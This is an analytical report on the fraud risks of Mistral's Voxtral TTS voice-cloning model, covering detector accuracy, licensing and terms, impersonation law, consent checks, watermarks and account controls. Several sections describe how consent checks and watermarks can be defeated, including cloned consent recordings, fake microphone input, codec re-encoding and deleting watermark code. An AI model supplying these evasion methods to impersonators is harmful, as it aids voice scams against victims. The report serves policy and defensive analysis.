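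Noise caused a similar problem, raising the error rate to 16.24%, but it was easier to fix. Adding noisy examples to the training data cut the rate to 2.55%. Developers can anticipate traffic noise and bad microphones, but they can't collect training examples from a generator that hasn't been released yet.

An independent test of newer systems gave even worse results. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) ran eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten generators, including Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four were at 47% or higher. One reached 57.86%, meaning it tended to rate synthetic speech as more genuine than real speech. Sharma and Wang suggest that it had learned to rely on features of its training recordings, such as patterns of silence, that indicated the opposite in the new ones.

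Ordinary processing changed the results unpredictably. Compressing the audio to MP3 raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while adding white noise lowered it to about 18%. Reducing the audio to 8,000 measurements per second, the traditional rate for telephone calls, raised the error rate only to 29.5%. A voice message compressed and forwarded through an app could therefore be harder to check than a call.

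These were published research detectors, which Sharma and Wang did not retrain. Commercial products that are regularly updated may do considerably better. Müller and Choong's in-house detector was right 94.5% of the time on the clips in their game, far more often than the human players. But it was trained on a mix of public and internal recordings, which may have included speech from some of the same generators. Its accuracy also fell to 83.7% on systems that generate speech codes in sequence, the family closest to Voxtral TTS's main transformer.

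The difficulty seems likely to last. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that systems of this kind produce speech that is acoustically closer to a human's, which leaves detectors fewer differences to find. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, calls fakes made by previously unseen methods a fundamental problem for the field. King adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

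No published study appears to have tested detectors or speaker verification on Voxtral TTS by name. It is not among the ten generators in Sharma and Wang's test, or the eight cloning models in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of another detector. The January 2026 version of *MLAAD* (2024), a large collection of synthetic speech that researchers use to train detectors, has samples from 140 models but came out two months before Mistral released Voxtral TTS. *Spooftral* (2026) examines whether Mistral's Voxtral listening model can detect fake speech, but it uses older collections of fake speech and doesn't test Voxtral TTS.

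This gap should be fairly easy to fill, because open weights help people who build detectors as well as those who want to misuse the model. Developers can generate as much speech as they like with the public download's preset voices and train detectors on it. The download includes every component of the hosted service except the encoder, so any traces the model leaves in that speech would probably appear in cloned voices too.

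### Why most alarms could be false

Even a detector that works well on new generators would have trouble screening ordinary telephone calls, because nearly all of them are genuine. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of the clones but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls.

Out of 100,000 calls, 100 use a clone, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

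95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 warnings would therefore be about genuine callers, and people would probably soon start to ignore the warnings. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Its third row uses the 29% error rate of the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test.

| Assumptions, per 100,000 calls | Clones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
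|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cloned, 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| The same, with 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 cloned, 71% caught, 29% false alarms | 71 | 28,971 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 cloned, 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching the last few clones does. If the detector in the first row caught every clone, that share would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Barrington and colleagues argue that any tool for live calls would need exceedingly high accuracy to avoid false alarms and a false sense of security.

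The last row suggests a more practical use. A bank could run the detector only on calls that are already suspicious, such as those asking for a large transfer to a new account. Clones would probably be more common among these calls, so an alarm would be more likely to be correct. The bank could then call the customer back on a known number, which takes little effort if the alarm is false.

A correct alarm would still show only that the voice is synthetic. The caller might be a company's legitimate voice agent or someone who uses a speech device because of an illness. A human impostor speaking in their own voice would not set off the alarm.

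## The licence, the terms of use and the law on impersonation

A voice scam is a crime in most countries, whatever software produces the voice. Mistral also releases the public download under a copyright licence and sets contract terms for its customers. Of the two, only the contract terms prohibit impersonation, and they don't bind someone who simply downloads the model.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they forbid | What can follow a breach |
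|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on the download (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Anyone who copies, modifies or shares the public weights | Commercial use, and sharing without credit | Loss of permission, a copyright lawsuit |
| Mistral's terms | Customers of the hosted service and businesses with private copies | Impersonation, fraud, cloning without explicit consent | Closed account, report to the authorities |
| National law | Everyone within a country's jurisdiction | Fraud, and some other uses of a person's voice | Prison, fines, damages |

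### The licence on the download

CC BY-NC 4.0 is one of six standard copyright licences from the non-profit Creative Commons. It requires credit to the creator ("BY") and rules out commercial use ("NC"). The full text, which appears in SPDX's *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International*, allows anyone to copy the model, modify it and share the result for non-commercial purposes, worldwide and free of charge. Anyone who shares a copy must credit Mistral, link to the licence and mention any changes.

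The licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This depends on the purpose of the use rather than on who the user is. A teacher could make free listening exercises with the preset voices, but a shop could not use them to answer customer calls. It is less clear whether the definition covers a firm that tries out the model before buying the hosted service.

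A voice scam would probably also breach the licence's non-commercial condition, because the scammer is after money. But someone who used the model to humiliate a colleague or mislead voters, with no money involved, would not breach that condition.

The earlier Voxtral models were released under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, according to Slator. Neither licence has a rule against impersonation, so the change restricted commercial use without adding a safety rule.

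On Hugging Face, Mistral attributes the change to the licence on the preset voices, not to misuse. The voices come from speech datasets such as EARS, CML-TTS, IndicVoices-R and Arabic Natural Audio, and Mistral says the voices carry the CC BY-NC licence, which the model "inherits". This is a plausible reason for restricting the voices. It is less clear why the weights need the same licence, since the voices are in separate files and Mistral could perhaps have licensed the two differently.

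On the same page, under the heading "Responsible Use", Mistral tells users that they are "responsible for complying with applicable laws and avoiding misuse". In the licence section, it forbids any use that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights". Where the law gives people rights in their own voice, cloning someone's voice without permission would break this rule.

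These lines may have little legal force. The standard licence treats any arrangement outside its text as separate, and Creative Commons says users are encouraged, but not required, to respect a licensor's extra requests. Mistral could argue that its ban is a condition of using the model, and a user could reply that the standard licence already gave permission. The dispute would rarely matter, because a use that violates someone's rights is already unlawful.

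The licence covers copyright and a few similar rights but not publicity or privacy rights, so it does not give users of Voxtral TTS permission to imitate anyone.

The licence also does little to stop users from replacing the encoder that Mistral withheld. Users may modify the model and share modified versions for non-commercial purposes. A hobbyist who built a working substitute could therefore publish a version of Voxtral TTS that clones voices, and Mistral would have no obvious ground under the licence to object.

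Mistral may also be unable to enforce the licence's non-commercial condition against some businesses. Creative Commons explains that its licences take effect only where copyright or a similar right exists, and only for uses that would otherwise need permission. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights, which are numbers produced by automatic training, qualify for copyright. If they don't, a business in some countries might be able to ignore the condition. Creative Commons also advises against using its licences for software, though it knows of no case in which a court has held one of its licences unenforceable.

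### Mistral's terms for audio products

Mistral AI (2026) included a clause on audio products in its terms for businesses that run its models on their own hardware. The terms took effect on 25 March 2026, a day before Voxtral TTS launched. Customers may not use audio products for unlawful purposes, including "to impersonate others, clone voices without explicit consent, or engage in fraud". They must also disclose that audio is AI-generated where the law requires it.

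The same wording appears in several other contracts. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found it in Mistral's consumer terms in April 2026 (*Audio Voice Cloning Restrictions*) and in the terms for business customers of the hosted service in May (*Audio Products and Voice Cloning Restrictions*). In the version of 25 September 2026, parts of the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* match the earlier text. Customers who get Mistral's models through a cloud provider or reseller accept the clause under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026).

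The clause does not define "explicit consent", so it leaves unclear whether a spoken yes is enough or Mistral expects a signed document. Because the clause lists impersonation as an example of an unlawful purpose, a comedian who parodies a politician could argue that the ban covers only unlawful impersonation.

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which applies to everyone on Mistral's platform, contains a broader ban. It prohibits impersonation as a form of fraud and scams, along with phishing, and separately forbids content that violates someone's privacy. In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Privacy Violation Prohibition* recorded a longer privacy rule that expressly covers using another person's voice without prior consent.

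Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) has no separate audio clause in the version effective 7 April 2026. Consumers in this area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) must also follow the Usage Policy, however, and two general rules in the terms apply well to voice cloning. Users must have every permission they need for the material they upload, which would include a reference clip. They also must not present the model's output as the work of a human, as an impersonator does when using a cloned voice on a call.

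### Whether the terms reach the download

None of these rules binds an ordinary person who downloads Voxtral TTS from Hugging Face. The Usage Policy covers products on Mistral's platform and excludes its "open-source AI models and products". ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* reported that the exclusion was still in place in July 2026, and its *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) reported no change to the policy's scope in September.

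Voxtral TTS is not strictly open source, because its licence doesn't allow commercial use, which the usual definition requires. The policy still doesn't cover the download, since it applies only to products that people access on Mistral's platform.

The audio clause doesn't apply to the download either. The terms for use on a customer's own hardware apply to businesses that have signed an order form with Mistral, and a person who downloads the public files hasn't signed anything. That leaves the copyright licence, the two lines on Hugging Face and the general law.

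The contracts contradict each other on businesses with private copies. The audio clause requires these customers to follow the Usage Policy, but the policy excludes products on a customer's own infrastructure. The contradiction probably makes little difference, because the clause repeats the most important bans. It matters more that the clause covers these businesses, because some of them may have received the encoder that Mistral left out of the public release.

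### What Mistral can do about a breach

On the hosted service, Mistral can suspend or close the account of a customer who breaks the rules and, where appropriate, report them to the authorities. Consumers in the European Economic Area normally get a warning and a chance to fix the breach, unless it calls for immediate closure. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) reserve the right to act at once. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service*, the consumer terms for people outside the European Economic Area have limited Mistral Studio and the API to business customers since August 2026.

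Mistral may monitor use by automated means, and it also relies on reports from the public. In June 2026, it replaced its email address for reports with a web form, as ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) recorded. It also changed a promise to "investigate promptly" to one to take the necessary measures as soon as possible. Few scam victims are likely to use the form, because they cannot easily find out which company's model produced the voice.

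For businesses that run private copies, Mistral can conduct an audit once a year, with ten business days' notice. If it finds unauthorised use, it can charge extra fees or require the customer to destroy unauthorised copies. Because the audits are infrequent and announced in advance, they are a poor way to catch fraud, though they may catch a business that has installed too many copies.

Mistral also tries to limit its own liability for misuse. The audio clause disclaims all liability for a customer's non-compliant use. Customers who come through a partner must cover Mistral's costs if their breach of the terms leads to a legal claim by a third party. For consumers outside the EU, the November 2025 terms cap Mistral's total liability at $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

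These provisions govern claims between Mistral and its customers. A pensioner who loses savings to a cloned voice has no contract with Mistral, so the disclaimer can't take away any right the pensioner has to sue. Finding a legal basis for the claim would be harder, since courts are usually reluctant to make the supplier of a general-purpose tool pay for a stranger's crime. The contract with partner customers suggests that Mistral considers such claims possible, because it specifies who would pay.

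### Fraud laws

Fraud laws mostly concern the lie and its purpose, so prosecutors don't need to show that a scammer used AI. In the United States, the federal crime of wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by deception through interstate calls or messages. It carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. Using a real person's identity to commit the fraud can add two years for aggravated identity theft.

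In England and Wales, the maximum sentence for fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006 is ten years in prison. The offence is complete once someone dishonestly makes a false statement in order to gain money or cause a loss, even if the victim hangs up. The Act also covers false statements made to machines, so playing a cloned voice to a bank's speaker verification system would count as a false statement.

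The Fraud Act also makes it a crime to make or supply an article for use in fraud, and an article can be a computer program or file. A person who prepares cloned recordings for a gang could therefore be guilty without speaking to a victim. The supplier must know that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend it for that use. This would be very difficult to prove against a company that sells a general text-to-speech model.

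French law has a similar general offence, *escroquerie*, with up to five years in prison and a fine of €375,000. Article 226-8 of the penal code fits cloning more closely. Since 2024, it has covered sharing AI-generated audio of a person's words with the public or a third party without that person's consent, unless it is obvious or stated that the audio is artificial. The basic penalty is up to one year in prison and a fine of €15,000. A fake voice message from a son to his mother would seem to be covered even if it didn't ask for money.

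Since October 2025, Italian law has made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices of a person without their consent if doing so causes them unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

### US rules on impersonation and artificial voices

Two US agencies have rules that bear more directly on voice scams. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against posing as a business or government agency took effect in April 2024. It allows the FTC to seek refunds for victims and fines of more than $50,000 per violation. A scammer who used one of Voxtral TTS's preset voices to pose as a bank employee would break this rule.

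The rule does not cover someone who poses as a private individual, such as a grandchild. In February 2024, the FTC proposed closing this gap. An early version of the proposal would also have made companies liable for supplying tools that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for impersonation, which could have affected cloning services that ignore warning signs. The FTC had not adopted the extension by the end of 2025. Someone who poses as a grandchild to ask for money is still committing wire fraud, so the gap affects which agency can act and what it can demand.

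The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent. Its rules for home lines are somewhat looser. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates calls, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under this law. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately.

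This rule also covers honest businesses, so a company that uses Voxtral TTS for sales calls to US mobile phones needs consent first, even if the voice imitates nobody. The FCC's reading may face challenges, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts do not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act. A court would probably still agree that a computer-generated voice is artificial. However, a voice message sent through a chat app may not count as a call.

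The best-known case shows that authorities can act against voice cloning under laws that don't mention it. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a law against false caller ID, because the calls had displayed someone else's number. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025. He was a US resident and admitted organising the calls, so he was much easier to pursue than an anonymous gang abroad.

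### Rights in one's own voice

The person whose voice a scammer copies is also a victim and may have a separate claim, which in the United States depends mainly on state law. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that Ford's advertising agency had wronged the singer Bette Midler under California law by hiring another singer to imitate her in a commercial. Illinois extended its publicity law to digital replicas in January 2025.

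Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, whether actual or simulated. It covers people who make an unauthorised imitation available to the public, so a private scam call may fall outside it. It also applies to anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without authorisation. Voxtral TTS has many ordinary uses, so this is probably not its primary purpose.

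There was no federal equivalent at the end of 2025. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress that April, would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance.

European countries reach similar results through different laws. German courts protect the voice as part of a general right of personality. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in videos. The United Kingdom has no general right in one's own voice. Denmark's government proposed such a right in 2025, as part of a plan to protect people against realistic digital imitations.

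People can also use EU data protection law to challenge voice cloning. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company that collects clips to clone strangers' voices needs a legal basis. Separate EU rules require providers to mark synthetic audio.

These rights are most useful against people and companies that can be identified and located. Lehmann could sue because the videos appeared on a known channel. A mother whose cloned voice is used in a call to her daughter may have a good claim against the caller but not know who the caller is.

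### Whether the licence affects misuse

The licence is close to worthless as a direct restraint on scammers. A common objection to such licences is that criminals ignore them, and someone willing to risk 20 years in prison for wire fraud will not worry about a copyright claim from Mistral. The company also cannot see what people do with the download, so it would rarely learn of a breach.

A better argument for the licence is that it restrains legitimate businesses, which have lawyers and stand to lose from a breach. A start-up can't sell an app built on the public weights without legal risk, and neither can a hosting company charge for access to them. A website that stores modified copies can take them down if Mistral complains of a breach. Restraining these businesses matters because they make the technology easy to use, and many scammers would rather pay for a simple app than install a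 model themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the licence has this effect. According to the Hugging Face page for Voxtral TTS in June 2026, none of the site's "inference providers", outside companies that run models for its users, offered the model. The page also linked to 17 web demonstrations that used the model and to 12 compressed versions of it. Hobbyists had clearly taken it up while these companies had not. A non-commercial licence would tend to produce this pattern, though low demand for a model with fixed voices could also explain it.

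Even so, the licence probably prevents very little impersonation. It allows a free cloning app built with a substitute encoder, provided nobody makes money from it. A company that wants to sell voice cloning can choose another free model with a more permissive licence. Companies that stay with Voxtral TTS have to buy access from Mistral. This may be the licence's most useful effect on safety, because those customers have accepted a ban on impersonation and Mistral can close their accounts.

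### Existing copies after deprecation

Mistral's decision to deprecate Voxtral TTS on 31 October 2026 did not change anyone's right to use the downloadable weights. Mistral still lists them under CC BY-NC 4.0 on the model's documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, where it recommends Voxtral Mini TTS 3 for new projects.

Mistral can't withdraw the licence from people who follow it. Under CC BY-NC 4.0, it may stop distributing the files at any time, but doing so does not end the permission. According to Creative Commons, anyone who receives the material can rely on the licence for as long as copyright lasts. Someone who breaks the conditions automatically loses the permission, without affecting other users, and regains it by correcting the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

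Anyone who receives a copy of the files gets the same licence directly from Mistral, even if the copy comes from a friend or another website. If Mistral deleted its Hugging Face page, people could still lawfully share the compressed versions that other developers have published there.

Mistral can recall private copies of a model more easily than public ones. Customers who get a model through one of Mistral's partners must destroy every copy within seven days of the end of their contract and certify that they have done so. Mistral also marks each copy of the weights it supplies through partners, so that it can trace a leak to the customer responsible.

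## Consent checks, watermarks and control of access

Mistral's contracts forbid cloning people's voices without their consent, but Mistral can enforce them only after it learns of a violation. Technical safeguards can block a clone before it is made or leave a trace that helps investigators afterwards. Mistral documents few such safeguards for Voxtral TTS.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Hosted service | Download |
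|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Confirm that the speaker agreed | None documented | None documented, though the download cannot clone new voices as released |
| Text filter | Refuse certain scripts | Yes | None documented |
| Watermark | Let software recognise generated speech | None documented | None documented |
| Account controls | Identify customers and cut them off | Yes | No |

Companies sometimes keep safeguards secret to avoid helping fraudsters, and Mistral may run some that it does not describe. It could add a watermark without telling anyone, but a consent check would be hard to hide because the customer would have to take part in it.

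### What Mistral asks of someone who uploads a clip

A notice above Mistral's instructions for saving a voice repeats the ban on impersonation and on cloning without explicit consent. The API does not require the speaker's name or any evidence of permission.

This was still the case in late November 2026, after Mistral had launched the model's successor. Mistral's *Audio Voices*, the technical reference for these requests, lists everything a developer can enter about a new voice, including a description, tags and a colour, but it has no field for consent. Someone could therefore ignore the notice and clone a stranger's voice from a podcast without making a false statement to Mistral.

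Relying on a promise was common in the industry a year before Voxtral TTS. In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a study of voice-cloning products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*, the researchers easily used those four products to clone a voice from publicly accessible audio. The products had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent or limit users to their own voices. Four of the services also made custom clones for free.

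The study tested whether unauthorised cloning was possible. It didn't measure how often customers did it or how much fraud the products caused. Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards might break existing consumer protection laws, and called for a technical check of the speaker's consent. Judging by its documentation, Voxtral TTS would have been grouped with the four products that had minimal safeguards.

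### How a spoken consent check works

Some competitors have since gone further. On 23 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which can recreate a voice from a 30-second sample. According to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026), the user must supply a recording of the voice's owner giving consent aloud, and Google's system checks that it matches the speaker in the sample before creating the voice.

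Speechify, one of the six companies in the Consumer Reports study, has published a more detailed account of a similar check. Its customers used to type in the speaker's name and email address as a statement of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement:

1. The customer enters the speaker's name, and Speechify issues a phrase that expires after a short time and works only once.
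2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the customer uploads the recording along with the sample to be cloned.
3. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording and compares the words with the phrase.
4. Speechify compares the voice in the recording with the voice in the sample. If either comparison fails, it refuses to create the clone.

The last step, matching the voice, matters most. An earlier version of Speechify's check covered only the words, so an account holder could read the phrase and then clone somebody else's voice. Speechify announced in *API*, a notice to developers, that it had fixed this and would now reject a recording if the voice did not match the one being cloned.

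Speechify switched off the typed statement on 23 September, the day of Google's release. It gave developers much less notice than its usual 12 months because it considered cloning without a check "a safety liability". However, voices customers had already created kept working, including any made without permission.

Mistral already has much of the technology for a consent check. Its transcription models could check the spoken words, and its researchers used a speaker recognition network to score their clones. The main drawback would probably be inconvenience to customers. The check would also have to cover clips that developers attach to a single request, because one that applied only to saved voices would be easy to avoid.

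### How consent checks fail

An impersonator could get around a spoken consent check by making the consent recording with another cloning tool. To get a Gemini clone of a politician, for example, they could have a free model read the consent statement in the politician's voice. The check then depends on speaker verification, which accepted many clones in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. Google's and Speechify's systems may do better, particularly if they also check for signs of synthetic speech.

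An attacker who can pass a consent check with a cloned voice already has a usable clone, so the check mostly protects against people who don't have another cloning tool. The attacker might still want a more convincing copy, but the first clone would be good enough for many scams.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends recording directly from a microphone and refusing uploaded files, so that a user can't submit an existing recording. It also suggests having the speaker read a sentence of about 20 words that names the cloning model and states their consent. Few people have said such a sentence by chance, and it would be hard to trick someone into reading it without realising what it was for. An attacker could still play synthetic speech into the microphone, or use easily found software that makes an audio file look like a live microphone.

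The recorded consent sentence can also serve as the reference clip, since modern models need only a few seconds of speech. The software then clones the voice that gave consent, and the user cannot submit a recording of someone else. However, the clip also sets the mood of the copy, and a person reading a legal statement may sound flat.

Consent checks also turn away some legitimate users. A person who has lost their voice to illness may want to recreate it from old home videos but can't read a new phrase aloud for the check. A family or film studio with permission to recreate a dead person's voice has the same problem. A service could handle these cases by hand, but fraudsters could then pretend to qualify for an exception.

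Even a perfect consent check confirms only that the speaker agreed to the cloning. An actor might agree to a clone for an audiobook and later find the customer using it for fake advertisements. The check can't detect this misuse, although the recording of the actor's consent would help identify the customer's account.

### How a watermark works

A watermark can help after a voice has been cloned. It is a signal that the generator adds to its speech. The signal is too faint to hear but can still be easy to detect with software built to look for it.

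Suppose a company keeps a secret pattern of random +1s and −1s, one for each measurement of air pressure in the recording. It multiplies the pattern by a small number *a* and adds it to the speech:

marked speech = speech + *a* × pattern

To look for the watermark, the software multiplies each measurement by the matching number in the pattern and takes the average. Because both +1 and −1 give 1 when multiplied by themselves, the result is:

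score = *a* + average of (speech × pattern)

The speech is unrelated to the random pattern, so the second term consists of positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel out. If the typical strength of the speech is 1, the remainder is usually about 1/√N, where N is the number of measurements.

A ten-second recording at 24,000 measurements per second has 240,000 measurements, so the remainder is typically about 0.002. A watermark 2% as strong as the speech adds 0.02 to the score, nearly ten times the remainder. In a one-second recording, the watermark adds only about three times the typical remainder, so short recordings are harder to check.

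The company could set the detection threshold at five times the typical remainder, which unmarked speech would exceed by chance about once in 3.5 million recordings. A watermark can therefore avoid most of the false alarms that make ordinary detectors hard to use on telephone calls. But it can be used to detect only speech from generators whose makers added it, so the absence of a watermark is not evidence that a voice is real.

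Modern watermarks usually replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks trained together. One hides a signal where the voice will mask it, and the other detects it. Google told The Next Web that every clip from its Gemini audio models carries its watermark, SynthID. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, people can upload an audio clip to the Gemini chatbot and ask whether Google's AI created or altered it.

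Copies of real voices made with Gemini 3.8 also carry content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and editing history that follow a standard from the industry group C2PA. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* cautions that these credentials cannot show definitively whether a file is AI-generated. They are also easy to lose because they are attached to the file, not embedded in the sound, so someone who hears the clip over a telephone line does not receive them.

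Mistral's launch announcement, which covers both the hosted service and the downloadable model, mentions neither a watermark nor content credentials. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in SynthID, Google's watermarking technology. Mistral is not among them, but the list gives examples and may be incomplete.

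### Compression, telephone lines and re-recording

A watermark has to survive the processing that follows generation. MP3 compression discards detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, the same kind of detail that holds a watermark. If compression reduced the pattern in the example to a quarter of its strength, the score for a ten-second recording would fall from about ten times the typical remainder to about two and a half times, too low for the detector to flag it. The recording would have to be 16 times as long to restore the original score.

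Telephone lines remove even more of a watermark, because a traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while Voxtral TTS audio can contain frequencies up to 12,000 hertz. A watermark spread evenly over the full range of the audio would lose about three-quarters of its energy. Developers can concentrate the watermark in the telephone range, but people hear those frequencies well, so it has to be fainter or listeners may hear it.

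Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echo and background noise and disrupts the timing. In the simple version, a shift of a single measurement misaligns the whole pattern with the recording, and the score drops sharply. The software can try many shifts, but a slight change in playback speed makes the search much harder. Developers of neural watermarks add such distortions during training, which helps with the ones they anticipate.

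Someone who wants to remove a watermark can choose a distortion that its developers didn't anticipate. One option is to run the audio through a speech codec, an encoder and decoder pair like the one in Voxtral TTS. A codec is designed to keep only what it needs to reproduce the speech, so it would probably remove much of the watermark. Mistral withheld its codec's encoder, but other codecs are freely available.

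Even a watermark that was impossible to remove would not help most victims of voice scams, because they hear the voice on a telephone and have no software to detect the watermark. Watermarks are more useful for voice messages, which recipients can save and check, and for investigators trying to identify which company's tool a scammer used. Telephone companies could check calls automatically, but they would need access to the detection software for every watermark in common use.

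### Why the download can't enforce a watermark

On its hosted service, Mistral could watermark the audio before sending it. The customer would never receive an unmarked version and would have to damage the recording to remove the watermark.

When the model runs on a user's own computer, the decoder produces the finished sound, and a watermark would normally be added afterwards in a separate step that the user controls. Because vLLM is open source, anyone with a little programming knowledge could delete the lines that add the watermark, or use a version from which someone else had already removed them.

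A developer can make a watermark harder to remove by training the decoder itself to produce marked speech. An ordinary user would then have no separate watermarking step to delete and would probably leave the watermark in place. A skilled user could still remove it by retraining the decoder or passing the finished audio through another codec. This approach could help limit casual misuse, which may be the most that a publisher of open weights can expect.

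It is too late to add either kind of watermark to the March model. Mistral could replace the files on Hugging Face with a watermarked version, but copies already downloaded would still work without a watermark.

### The EU duty to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, including speech, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026.

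The EU gave existing systems more time in a late amendment, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says was published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both dates have passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

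The hosted version of Voxtral TTS dates from March, so it fell under the December deadline. Mistral deprecated it at the end of October, but the duty should still apply as long as customers can use it. Voxtral 3 came out in October. If regulators regard it as a new system, it had to comply immediately. If they regard it as an update to the existing service, the December date may have applied.

The law does not prescribe a technique. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes that the European Commission has found no single method that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several, such as watermarks and metadata. For example, metadata alone would not work for raw audio, the fastest format for live streaming, because the format consists only of sound measurements and cannot store anything else. Any mark would have to be a signal in the sound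 itself.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published on 10 June. The European Commission (2026) lists Mistral among the signatories of the part on marking. This commitment is the best public evidence that Mistral intends to mark its synthetic speech, but its voice documentation from November 2026 does not describe a watermark or how customers can check for one.

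The code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields. Otherwise, a bank that receives a suspicious recording might have to run every company's detector, because it doesn't know which company's tool produced the recording. If it ran 50 detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, nearly 5% of genuine recordings would set off at least one. Signatories can meet the requirement through a shared detection service, for example, or by embedding a public signpost in the audio that shows which detector to use.

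### How the duty applies to open weights

The marking duty applies to AI systems, and the downloadable Voxtral TTS is arguably only a model. A model is a component of a system, which is something people can use, such as an app or a website. Mistral Studio and the company's voice agents fit that description fairly well, but the weights on Hugging Face fit it less well because they need other software to produce sound.

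The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines encourage model providers to build in marking, even though Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Similarly, companies that release models separately from systems can follow the code voluntarily, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Mistral's signature of the code therefore does not show whether the company accepts any duty for the downloadable model.

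The duty does apply to someone who builds a product with the weights and offers it in the EU. That could include the maker of a free web demo, since the Act also covers free systems. The Act exempts some free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50. Regulators are much more likely to pursue companies with many users than hobbyists.

A scammer who runs the model privately will ignore the duty to mark recordings. The duty is more likely to affect fraud by changing the commercial services that scammers might otherwise use, because a marked recording is easier to trace to a provider that has the customer's details.

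### What accounts can reveal

Mistral has account details and records of saved voices only for its hosted service. Every request includes an account key, and paying for the service normally leaves a card or bank record. For each saved voice, Mistral's system records the time of creation and can attach a user identifier, and the customer can download the original clip later. If the police linked a scam recording to Mistral, these records could lead them to an account.

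Mistral could also use the records to answer a complaint. A person who suspects that someone has cloned their voice could send in a recording, and the company could compare it with the stored clips. The search might miss clips that developers had attached to a single request, and it would raise its own privacy questions because it involves analysing every voice in the library. Mistral's documentation does not describe such a search.

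Before generating speech, Mistral's hosted service checks the text that customers submit and rejects some requests with an error message. This could stop openly abusive or threatening scripts, but it is less suited to voice scams, because their wording is often ordinary. "Mum, I've lost my phone, call me on this number" could come from a novelist, a genuine user or a thief. To tell them apart, the filter would need information about whose voice the customer was using and where the audio would go.

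Monitoring an account for unusual behaviour has a similar weakness. A customer who clones hundreds of voices in a day would stand out, although a dubbing company might do the same. A careful scammer needs much less activity than that. Generating 100 scripts of 30 seconds each would cost about 60 cents at the March price and would look like a developer's trial of the service.

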